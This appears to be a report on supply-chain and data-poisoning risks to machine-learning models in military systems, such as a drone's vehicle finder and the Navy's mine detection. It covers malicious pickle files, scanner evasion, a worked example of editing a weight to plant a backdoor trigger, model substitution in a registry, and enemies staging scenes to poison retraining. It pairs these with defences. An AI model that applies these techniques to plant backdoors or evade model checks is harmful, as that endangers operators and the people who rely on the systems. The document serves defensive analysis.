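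*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have warned about pickle since at least 2011. Malicious pickle models have since turned up on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Some stole credentials, and others gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. It stores the parameters and a description of each table, so a program can load them without calling any function named in the file. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits.

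ONNX, a format for moving models between tools, stores a model's calculation steps as well as its parameters, so someone who edits an ONNX file can add a step or change a parameter. Kellas and colleagues report that an attacker could abuse some ONNX operations in specific settings, though they know of no real attack. A reviewer can at least list the steps and compare them with the design.

Converting a model to safetensors doesn't remove the danger if the old pickle file stays available. Publishers often keep it next to the new one for people with older software, and a developer's script may still download it.

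### Flaws in safe loaders and scanners

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that allows a pickle file to call only functions on a short approved list. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even in this mode. Version 2.6 fixed it. A weapon program that had frozen its software at an earlier, approved version could have been exposed while its engineers believed the restricted mode was safe.

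The restricted mode also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had a model that could not be loaded in this mode. Some library maintainers respond by turning the restriction off for their users.

The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, instead reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. But Qin and colleagues point out that it refused to load 36 of 51 YOLO models. Liezenga and colleagues trained object detectors from this family on military vehicles, so a developer of the drone's vehicle finder might be tempted to turn such protection off.

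Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Engineers who see that many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

Scanners also miss real attacks. A model file may be an archive containing pickle instructions, which the scanner has to find in the same place as the loader. When attackers packed files so that the two read from different places, PickleScan and two other scanners could not analyze any of them. Qin and colleagues also found a way to hide a dangerous function behind an entry in a lookup table that the file changes during loading. ModelScan passed every file that used this trick, while PickleScan flagged them all.

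The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, traces a model file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones and classifies each function by its purpose. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The same team built both the scanner and the benchmark, so an attacker who studied DITTO might evade it more often.

### Surveys of public model hubs

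Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 of its repositories, all with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in about 44.9%. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of them.

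New publishers seem to be moving to safer formats, but the two figures don't measure the size of the change because the studies counted differently. Kellas and colleagues included older repositories and identified formats by file name, while Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories and checked doubtful files. The general image model that a weapon's detector is built on may be several years old, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to that model's format.

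Hugging Face's scanner had labeled 5,840 of the 9,544 models safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. It had no valid result for the other 685. Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" models as false alarms, so even the most serious label is weak evidence of an attack.

A model can also run code without using pickle. Some repositories include Python programs that build an unusual model, and the user has to switch on an option that trusts them. The programs then run with the user's full rights, even if the parameters are in safetensors. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted repositories with such code on five hubs:

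| Hub | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The two smallest hubs are more relevant to the drone's developer than their size suggests. OpenMMLab's repositories mainly cover object detection and other vision tasks, while most of the custom-code models on Hugging Face generate text.

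Siddiq and colleagues ran one code checker on 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, and it reported at least one weakness in 2,824 of them (7.7%). Most of its findings were careless error handling rather than something an attacker could use directly. They also ran PickleScan and similar tools, which found nothing in the custom code that runs during loading because they mainly inspect saved models. A developer who relies on these tools alone would leave that code unchecked.

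### Bad parameters in a safe file

An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a finished model, without poisoning any training data. In a simplified version of the vehicle finder, the last layer adds up evidence for each class. One internal signal, h, is 4 when an image contains a certain painted mark and 0 otherwise. The parameter w sets how much that signal counts toward "truck":

truck score = 2 + w × h

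Suppose the model gives a marked tank a "tank" score of 9 and calculates the "truck" score as 2 + wh, where w is a weight and h is 4 for a marked tank and 0 for an unmarked one. With w = 0.1, the marked tank's truck score is 2.4, so the model correctly answers "tank". If the attacker changes w to 3, the truck score rises to 14 and the model answers "truck". An unmarked tank's truck score is 2 before and after the edit.

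A real model rarely has one signal that responds only to the attacker's mark, so the attacker would usually have to change many parameters, or briefly train a copy of the model on marked images and replace the original with it. Either way, the altered file can have the same size, format and layer shapes as the original. Comparing its hash with one recorded before the edit would reveal the change.

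The drone's developer can also inherit a backdoor from the general image model. With the usual loss for classifiers, a training step changes w by:

change in w = −η × (p − y) × h

Here η is the step size, p is the probability the model assigns to "truck", and y is 1 if the label is "truck" and 0 if it isn't. If none of the developer's images contains the mark, h is always 0, so the formula never changes w. Many training recipes also shrink each parameter slightly at every step, but at a typical 0.001% per step, w would only fall from 3 to about 2.7 after 10,000 steps.

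Developers usually replace the last layer when they adapt a model to new classes, which would remove this edit. A backdoor in the earlier layers is more likely to survive. In its road-sign experiment, *BadNets* kept those layers and retrained only the later ones, and the backdoor partly survived. Retraining every layer might weaken it further, but a developer who doesn't know the mark that triggers the backdoor can't directly check whether it is gone.

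### How an attacker can substitute a model in a registry

A model registry can also deliver the wrong model without anyone editing the right one. Suppose the developer has trained version 14 of the vehicle finder:

1. **Upload.** A training job logs in to the registry and uploads the files. An attacker with the job's access key can upload a different model under the developer's name. Siddiq and colleagues describe the same danger on public hubs, where users tend to trust a hijacked account because of its reputation.
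2. **Version name.** The registry lists the files as "vehicle-finder 14". If it allows overwriting, an attacker can put new files under the old name. On a public hub, an attacker can also publish an altered copy under a similar name, or take over the name of a deleted account if the hub allows names to be reused.
3. **Approval.** A reviewer reads the test results and approves version 14. If the registry attaches the approval to the name rather than to the files' hash, any files that later replace them are approved too.
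4. **Promotion.** An engineer moves a pointer called "production" from version 13 to version 14. Someone with permission to edit the pointer can aim it at a malicious upload.
5. **Download.** The integrating contractor's build job asks for "production" and packages whatever arrives. Siddiq and colleagues note that an attacker can also replace a cached copy on the user's side. Later builds may then use it without contacting the registry, where the original remains clean.

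An attacker who controls which model version a registry points to doesn't necessarily need a malicious model. They can point the registry back to an older version with a weakness that an enemy knows how to exploit. The older version's files are genuine, with a real approval and a valid signature, so a signature check alone would pass them.

Carelessness can have a similar effect. If testers download "production" on Monday and an engineer moves the pointer before the build job downloads it on Friday, the drone will carry a model that the testers have never seen.

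To prevent a model from being substituted after testing, testers should record the hash of the model they tested, and the build job should reject any model whose hash differs. The registry should also prevent people from approving models they uploaded, and require a second person to confirm any change to the hash or the pointer. These are ordinary software controls and cost little compared with training a model. There seems to be no public case of an attacker substituting a weapon's model this way, though a successful substitution might go unnoticed.

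The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives weapon programs a reason to keep their own checked copies of public models, because an attacker inside a registry may be able to bypass the protections on user accounts.

### What a signature proves

Programs can detect some substitutions by signing their models. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, signs a hash of the file, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. It also ties the signature to the signer's login identity and adds an entry to a log that others can check. A user who verifies the signature learns that the file hasn't changed since the holder of that identity signed it.

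A model has many files, so a signature under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an industry standard, covers a list of hashes for everything in the model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog this way. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures at download remains a manual step, and a signature gives no protection if nobody checks it.

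Developers also often sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that they may sign the parameters or the packaged program and leave templates and settings open to later changes. The attack in that study fails if the defender signs the whole release and verifies it when the model runs. On the drone, this would protect the confidence limit as well as the parameters.

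A signature doesn't prove that a model is harmless. A developer may unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and a dishonest engineer with a signing key could put a valid signature on a backdoored one.

### Signed originals and converted copies

The developer's signature also doesn't cover the version that runs on the drone, because the integrating contractor converts the model to fit a small processor. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this problem in compressed language models. The conversion looks roughly like this:

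Q = T(W, R, C, M; E)

The conversion that produces a compressed model depends on the original parameters, the recipe for rounding them, the data used to tune the rounding, the remaining files and the computer environment, such as the compiler's settings. A contractor can sign the compressed model, but the signature doesn't prove that the model came from the original parameters. To verify that, an independent engineer would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

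Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such models on Hugging Face, except for two that had no suitable file. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, which an outsider would need to rebuild the file exactly. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, and get identical files.

The problem looks fixable. For four of the repositories, the researchers could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. When they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A weapon contract could require the integrating contractor to deliver this information with the converted model.

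Checking only part of a model would miss small edits. If an attacker has altered m of its N blocks, and an inspector independently re-creates n blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about:

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

If an attacker altered 1,000 of the million blocks in a converted model file, an inspector who checked 3,000 blocks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the attacker altered only one block, the inspector would have to check 950,000 different blocks for the same chance. Rebuilding the whole file and comparing hashes would detect either change, if an untampered conversion always produces the same file. But if the original model has a backdoor, a perfect rebuild may reproduce it.

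### Build attestations and bills of materials

A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. Under SLSA, a common framework for such records, it identifies the service that built the file, the instructions and settings that service followed, and the hashes of the components it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For the vehicle finder, the record could name the exact dataset version, training code and general image model. Investigators could then trace a poisoned archive to the models trained on it.

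An AI bill of materials lists a model's components in a form that software can read. It can include datasets and earlier models, which the Department of War's definition of a bill of materials leaves out. CycloneDX, a standard for bills of materials, already has a version for machine learning.

A list of components doesn't show whether the components are sound, though. The publisher of the general image model may not know what was in the web images used to train it, so the developer's list could be honest and still lack that information.

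### Defense pipelines

Project Linchpin is the Army's best-known attempt to build a shared pipeline. Its mission was to set common standards and establish secure training environments for AI (U.S. Army, 2024). Engineers collect and validate sensor data, train models in a secure environment, deploy them to clouds and battlefield networks, and monitor their performance (European Security & Defence, 2025). The project also uses software bills of materials and records of where data came from. If engineers keep these records complete, the Army could identify most of the components behind a vehicle-detection model.

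Linchpin's current form is uncertain. In October 2025, Brigadier General Kevin Chaney expected the Army to rename it and move it under the service's next-generation network, but not to abandon the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*).

That network, Next Generation Command and Control, is also meant to bring in new models quickly. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that Joe Welch, who oversees the program, wants developers and soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field. Striveworks (2026), a contractor on the program, claims that operators can use its software to retrain or adapt a model "in minutes rather than months".

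Each adjustment would create a new model artifact. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that engineers have to compute a new hash and signature after every change. A unit that adjusts a model in the field must either hold a signing key, which an enemy could capture, or run the model unsigned until it can reach the registry.

The Army's Project ARIA includes a "model armory" for getting AI tools to soldiers near the front, according to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). The armory could serve as a registry of approved models, but the Army doesn't seem to have published how it will approve or sign them.

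Platform One, a software factory that the Air Force runs for programs across the Department, supplies shared build tools and a store of approved software containers called Iron Bank. A container packages a program with the other software it needs. Scanning containers for known flaws can catch an outdated version of PyTorch, but it can't find a backdoor in a model's parameters.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offers shared services such as the War Data Platform, which supplies data to programs. There seems to be no public evidence of a department-wide registry for weapon models, so the military services and their contractors probably keep their own.

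On 23 October 2026, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up the security accreditation of vendors' software, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). The Army plans to add advanced AI models to the security testing. These models may be good at finding malicious loading code, but there is little reason yet to expect them to find a backdoor by reading a machine-learning model's parameters.

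### What testers can get from a pipeline

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which also covers AI systems that contractors run for the Department, allows a model to inherit security controls from the platform that runs it. This makes sense for logins and access logs, but inherited controls do not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when an authorized engineer uploaded it.

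The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) encourages test organizations to share and reuse each other's results, and covers monitoring software bills of materials. Only about one of its more than 160 pages is about systems with AI. Reusing a result is safe only if the model hasn't changed, which a version name can't establish.

The Department of War's February 2026 cyber manual says automated software checks from the build pipeline will inform cyber test plans. Testers may need separate legal permission to attack the pipeline itself, but they can ask the program for the results of these checks. If the pipeline records the model's hash at upload, testing, approval and release, testers can check whether the model they tested is the one the contractor packaged for the drone.

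## Retraining on data collected in operations

Once crews are flying the drone, developers can use its video to train later versions of the vehicle finder. Retraining keeps the model useful when the enemy brings new vehicles or the season changes. It also lets an enemy influence the next version by placing objects in front of the camera, without breaking into a computer or bribing a labeller.

### From one version to the next

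Suppose version 14 of the vehicle finder is in service. Over a month, crews save one video frame per second from 28 two-hour flights, or about 200,000 frames. Nobody has time to label them all, so software selects the 1,000 that look most useful. Labellers draw boxes around the vehicles in those frames, and the developer adds them to the older images and trains version 15. The developer runs both versions on the same test images. If version 15 does well enough, an official approves it and maintenance crews load it.

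Some developers save time through continual learning, in which they start from the old version's parameters and train mostly on the new images. The model may then forget some of what it learned earlier, and damage to one version can carry over to the next.

A drone that saves one frame per second collects 300 frames of a painted tank by circling it for five minutes. That is more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor language models, although a model probably learns less from 300 views of one tank than from views of 300 different tanks.

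An enemy can poison retraining data even when the labels are correct, and *Mirage* demonstrated this with LiDAR. For example, an enemy could set out inflatable tanks with an odd heat pattern on the turret for several weeks, and analysts would correctly label them "decoy". Once the model associated the pattern with decoys, the enemy could put it on real tanks.

Wartime archives contain a lot of material that an enemy has arranged. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. Its founder called the footage food for AI. Much of it shows Russian equipment, positioned by soldiers who know that drones are watching. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has staged scenes to poison the archive, but an ordinary decoy could poison it by accident.

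### Project AMMO

The Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is probably the best-documented US case of retraining on field data. It updates the models that find mines in sonar and camera images from unmanned undersea vehicles. The models need frequent updates because seabeds differ from place to place. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) told Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. The Navy SBIR request for research proposals *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* acknowledges that models built for uniform seabeds can't separate targets from clutter in waters full of marine life.

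DIU, which buys commercial technology for the military, began the project with a Navy program office in 2022. ExecutiveBiz lists the five suppliers of tools and the main model developers. Together with the suppliers' own accounts, this gives the following division of work:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Navy program office | PMS 408 (Expeditionary Missions) |
| Selecting commercial suppliers | DIU |
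| Building the mine-finding models | Northrop Grumman, SeeByte, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Connecting the tools in one shared workspace | Domino Data Lab |
| Monitoring models and explaining their outputs | Fiddler AI |
| Preparing models for small onboard computers | Latent AI |
| Other machine-learning tools | Arize AI, Weights & Biases |
| Hosting | Amazon's government cloud |

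After the prototype, the project moved into production with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, according to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler is Selected for DoD’s APFIT Award to Accelerate Mission-Critical AI*.

In an exercise in fall 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that this cut the update time by 97%, from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days and retraining time from 12 months to six days. The deployment figure fits the 97%, because six days is about 3% of six months. These figures come from a supplier or the offices that sponsored the work, and no independent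 measurement seems to be public.

According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the Navy previously tied software updates to the vehicles' hardware maintenance, so a finished model could wait for a maintenance slot. The project separated the two schedules, so the saving doesn't necessarily mean that anyone checks the models less.

The Navy is expanding the project. It awarded $16.5 million in 2025, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the work was already growing beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy added a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026). Domino's chief operating officer claimed that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year.

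A force that lays mines could try the decoy trick on this loop. It could scatter harmless objects in an unusual casing, wait for the Navy to find them and label them as clutter, and later put explosives in the same casing. The Navy has an advantage over the drone's labellers, since a diver or robot can inspect an object on the seabed. But inspecting hundreds of objects takes time, and under its July 2026 AI strategy the Navy measures success by how quickly sensor data leads to an operational effect. No public account seems to explain how AMMO checks for objects that an enemy planted to be recorded.

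### Experiments on continual learning

Umer, Dawson and Polikar tested a backdoor attack on continual learning in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2020). They trained the model with a method that protects the parameters most important to earlier tasks, but adding a trigger and false labels to as little as 1% of one task's training data still planted a backdoor. Adding the trigger to images from an earlier task could then make the model seem to have forgotten that task. The images were handwritten digits, so the 1% figure may not apply to infrared video.

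Researchers often give the attacker powers that an enemy in the field lacks. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker can alter the images and labels of a small random subset of the current task's data. The attacker in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) knows the current model and dataset. An enemy who can only paint a tank has to guess which data the software will select and how a labeller will label the tank.

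The *Theory* paper is still useful for thinking about repeated attacks. It limits the average squared size of the attacker's change to a budget M, which the attacker can spend on a steady push in one direction or on random scatter. For a change η in a single number:

M = (mean of η)² + variance of η

With M = 0.04, the attacker can shift the data by 0.2 in the same direction every time, or scatter the shifts around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model keeps every shift, ten shifts in the same direction add up to 2.0, while ten random shifts typically add up to about 0.6 (0.2 × √10). An enemy who stages the same kind of scene every month is therefore more dangerous than one who tries something different each time.

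### How automatic selection can favor an attacker

Software that selects images for labelling often chooses those that confuse the current model most, because they tend to teach it more. This is called active learning. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three common ways to measure confusion. Suppose the model gives one frame probabilities of 98% "tank" and 2% "truck", and another 52% and 48%:

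| Measure | 98% / 2% frame | 52% / 48% frame | Software prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence: the highest probability | 0.98 | 0.52 | Low values |
| Margin: the gap between the top two | 0.96 | 0.04 | Low values |
| Entropy: −Σ p log₂ p | 0.14 bits | 1.00 bits | High values |

The second frame ranks higher on all three measures. An enemy can produce such frames without a copy of the model, for example by fixing a pipe to a truck to look like a gun barrel.

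If an enemy's staged scenes supply 200 of the month's 200,000 frames, a random selection of 1,000 would include about one of them. Software that selects the 1,000 most confusing frames could include all 200, so the enemy's share would rise from 0.1% of the video to 20% of the newly labelled images.

The damage then depends largely on the labellers. In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), researchers placed fabricated samples on the model's boundary between two classes. Even with correct labels, accuracy suffered for the first 15 labelled samples. It did not suffer in the long run, and later samples may have helped to refine the boundary. By contrast, the review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes an attack that works if the labels for such samples are somewhat noisy. The drone's developer shouldn't rely on the more reassuring 2017 result, because labellers are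 most likely to make mistakes on images at the boundary.

Adding randomness to the selection helps keep out the enemy's frames. If the software drew its 1,000 frames at random from the 10,000 most confusing ones, it would select about 20 of the enemy's 200. In the 2017 experiment, a different selection rule was hardly affected by the fabricated samples, but it picked too many samples from one class.

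### Small losses that pass every comparison

Suppose the developer scores each version on the same 2,000 images, each showing one tank, and approves a new version if its score is no more than 1 point below the previous one. Some tolerance is reasonable, because retraining can change a score slightly by chance. In 100 of the images, the tank is under a certain kind of camouflage net. An enemy stages scenes that make each new version miss 16 more of those:

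| Version | Tanks found, of 2,000 | Tanks found under the net, of 100 | Points lost since previous version | Points lost since version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,900 (95.0%) | 90 | – | – |
| 15 | 1,884 (94.2%) | 74 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1,868 (93.4%) | 58 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 1,852 (92.6%) | 42 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 1,836 (91.8%) | 26 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 19 | 1,820 (91.0%) | 10 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Every version passes, even though version 19 misses nine in ten of the tanks under the net. If the developer also rejected any version more than 2 points below version 14, version 17 would fail. A separate rule allowing a loss of at most 10 tanks under the net would stop version 15.

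Medical regulators face a similar problem when a manufacturer keeps updating approved software. Researchers call the gradual decline in performance "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Two stricter policies controlled it and still approved most useful updates. Chance mistakes also accumulate. If each comparison has a 5% chance of approving a harmful update, a developer who submits 20 harmful updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

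A weapon program can't copy those policies unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier statistical safeguards worked only if the data distribution stayed the same. Hospital patients change slowly and don't try to defeat the software, whereas an enemy changes tactics on purpose.

### Defenses and their costs

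The developer should keep a fixed set of test images and score every version of the model on it, both overall and by type of vehicle and disguise. The set will become dated, so the developer will also need to add new images, but should score them separately. If field images gradually replaced the old ones, staged scenes could enter the test as well as the training data.

The developer can quarantine new images until another source, such as a second sensor or an intelligence report, confirms what they show. A 30-day hold would extend a six-day update to 36 days, still a fifth of the six months AMMO's updates used to take. For an urgent threat, the program could immediately train a temporary model on the new images and keep them out of the permanent archive until someone confirms them.

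**Limits on influence.** A cap of 10 frames per vehicle would cut the circling drone's 300 frames to 10, and an enemy would need 25 staged tanks to contribute 250. The developer can also limit how far training moves the parameters by adding a penalty to the loss:

minimize over θ: L(θ) + λ × ‖θ − θ_previous‖²

Here λ sets how strongly training resists change. But ten small moves in the same direction still add up to a large one, as in the table above. Measuring the distance from a fixed, well-tested version instead would limit the total change, but would make it harder to learn about new vehicles.

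Crews can return to an earlier version of the model if they still have it and someone notices the problem. If the model is retrained every six days and staged video goes unnoticed in the training data for 90 days, 15 versions might be affected. The last clean version would not have been trained on vehicles that appeared since, so the developer would have to remove the bad images and retrain. That requires a record of which images went into each version.

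### What a test of one version shows about the next

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense manual that requires poisoning attacks in live-fire tests, also requires test plans to state "when, how, and how often models are trained". The plans must cover training during test events, identify the tests that follow that training, and track changes through data and model versions. The program manager must set criteria for further testing after fielding and plan for field data that harms the model. Test organizations must support returning to earlier versions.

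These rules require a program to describe its loop, but they set no maximum number of updates between full tests. A program that updated every six days would produce about 60 versions a year, too many for anyone to run a full adversarial assessment on each, and two could appear during a two-week red-team exercise. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists dynamic learning as a challenge and testing after acceptance as a method, but it is guidance rather than a directive.

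Much of what testers learn about version 14 will still apply to version 15. If the drone's radio, operating system and loading equipment haven't changed, neither have their weaknesses. But findings about what the model recognizes are much less likely to still apply. The Department of Defense warns that even repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and version 15 is also trained on new data, some of which an enemy may have arranged. If a red team failed to fool version 14 with a painted mark, that result is little evidence about a version trained after the enemy started painting tanks.

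A program could base its retest criteria on change since the last fully tested version rather than since the last update. In the example above, a 2-point limit would send version 17 back to the testers. New labelling staff or a new selection rule could also trigger a retest, because either can change every later version.

Testers can also run a test of the retraining loop. On a range, they could put a distinctive, harmless mark on several vehicles, have a drone record them, and send the video through the usual route. They would see whether the software selected the frames, whether a labeller questioned them, and whether a copy of the model trained on them passed the comparison. The program would need the labelling firm's agreement, and would have to keep that copy of the model off real drones and remove the frames from the archive afterwards. The findings would remain useful for later versions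 as long as the program kept the same labellers, selection rule and comparison.

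## Updating models in fielded weapons, and the precedent of electronic-warfare mission data

Once the developer has trained a new version of the vehicle finder and an official has approved it, someone has to install it on drones already in the field. The US military has long done something similar with mission data files, loadable data that a weapon's sensors use to recognize and respond to particular emitters, such as an enemy radar. When the enemy changes the radar, the Air Force can update the file without changing the aircraft's main program. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) set rules for this.

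### From a new radar signal to a loaded file

The rules now in use appear to be those in the U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021). A supplement for one base, the U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Programming* (2024), still built on that manual in March 2024. If an enemy missile radar began sending its pulses at a different interval, the change would go through these steps:

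1. **Detection.** Intelligence agencies record the new signal. A squadron in San Antonio runs software that compares intercepted signals with known ones and flags the difference. An aircrew can also start the process by reporting that its equipment misidentified a radar.
2. **Validation.** A reprogramming center asks intelligence analysts whether the radar really has a new mode. The center doesn't wait for the answer before it starts work.
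3. **Impact.** Engineers work out how the aircraft's equipment responds to the new signal, partly by testing it in a laboratory. They may recommend no action, new tactics, new data or software, or new hardware. They also send units interim advice.
4. **Reprogramming.** For most combat aircraft, the 53d Electronic Warfare Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida edits the mission data and tests it in a laboratory. The group checks that the field loading equipment accepts the file, and arranges a flight test if one is necessary.
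5. **Approval.** The center recommends the change to the major command, the headquarters that oversees the flying units. The command can then issue an implementation message, which authorizes units to load the file but doesn't order them to. A local commander makes the final choice.
6. **Distribution.** The center sends the file over the military's secret network, by email and through a shared distribution system.
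7. **Loading.** Maintenance crews install the file with portable equipment. Within 72 hours of finishing, the unit reports to its command and the reprogramming center.

Local rules can add another approval. The U.S. Air Force instruction for the 8th Fighter Wing requires directions from the major command as well as the consent of the wing's operations group commander. It names the secret network as the main route for new data and a separate secure connection as the backup.

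The manual sets deadlines by priority. In an emergency, the center works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours of validating that it is needed. The goal for urgent changes is to reach flying units within 72 hours. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled update. In every case, the total time from the enemy's first use of a new pulse to the update being loaded on an aircraft is longer, because someone must first notice the pulse.

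To save time, the center sends out emergency mission data before testing whether it works with the loading equipment. If that equipment later reports a fault, and engineers conclude that it is a false alarm caused by the new data, they can send crews a message to ignore the fault. This is reasonable in an emergency, but an attacker who could forge such a message might get crews to ignore a real warning. Major commands may also issue a standing authorization that lets crews load later changes without waiting for a new implementation message.

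The Air Force wants to reprogram even faster. An effort called Agile Integrated Reprogramming supports units that operate from scattered bases, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, wanted forces able to reprogram "at the speed of relevance". In December 2024, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that Colonel Larry Fenner, commander of the Air Force's Spectrum Warfare Wing, was looking for tools to automate parts of this work.

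### The F-35's reprogramming laboratory

The F-35 fighter depends heavily on its mission data load, which combines the files that its sensors and other mission systems need. The load affects where the sensors search and how they identify what they find. The U.S. Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin builds one load for testing and training, and one for each region where the aircraft might fight.

DOT&E criticized the laboratory for years. It described cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware in one report, and in a later one it found that the laboratory still lacked the equipment to fully test and optimize its data.

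The fiscal 2020 report gives the most detail. The laboratory uses signal generators to feed simulated enemy radar signals to the F-35's sensors. DOT&E reported that each of the two test lines had gone from three high-fidelity channels to eight in 2019, but the F-35 program's 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. Some equipment also couldn't deliver the signals to the sensors as they would arrive in open air. A file could therefore pass in the laboratory without being tested against anything like the signals on a crowded battlefield.

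The program office had cut funding for flight tests of new mission data. DOT&E objected because this left testing only in laboratories, which it considered inadequate. The program also planned to release new aircraft software every six months, but mission data usually took longer than the schedule allowed. Reprogramming tools worked only with specific software versions, and the laboratory had to support several combinations of processors and electronic-warfare equipment at once.

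It is unclear whether the laboratory has since caught up. DOT&E's newest public account, *F-35 Lightning II* in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), doesn't mention the laboratory. The problems may have eased, or the office may just have left them out.

Testers also ran cyber tests of the laboratory during the F-35's initial operational testing and had finished them by the end of 2020, according to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. According to the fiscal 2024 edition, they began new cooperative and adversarial assessments that year and planned to continue them in fiscal 2025.

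In fiscal 2025, the F-35's cyber testers held three of nine planned events, mostly because the team had lost people. DOT&E says the rest are being planned for fiscal 2026, but it doesn't say whether the laboratory's assessment was among those postponed.

The laboratory is a useful precedent for machine learning because it is a government site that makes loadable data, and testers examined it as part of the weapon. But even here, there are too few testers. DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2024 report that frequent software releases were straining the cyber teams, which would also have to test the environments where programmers write the software. It expects some new capabilities to reach units without full cyber testing until the Department has more testers.

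### What carries over to a model update

Like a new mission data file, a new vehicle-finding model changes what the weapon recognizes without changing its hardware, and it may be needed urgently because the enemy has changed something. Both require a laboratory with the weapon's real processor and realistic inputs. As the F-35 program showed, such a laboratory can lag far behind the product it supports.

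The enemy also supplies some of the evidence in both cases. A radar crew could transmit a false signal in the hope that the Air Force adds it to a file, much as a tank crew can stage a scene for the drone's camera. The Air Force's request for an independent intelligence assessment is a good example to follow in retraining. But a center that starts work before the assessment arrives still has to hold back or correct the file if the signal turns out to be false.

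The comparison is weaker when someone has to review the change. A simplified mission data entry might contain this rule:

If 9.2 ≤ frequency ≤ 9.4 GHz and 800 ≤ pulse interval ≤ 820 microseconds, display "missile radar".

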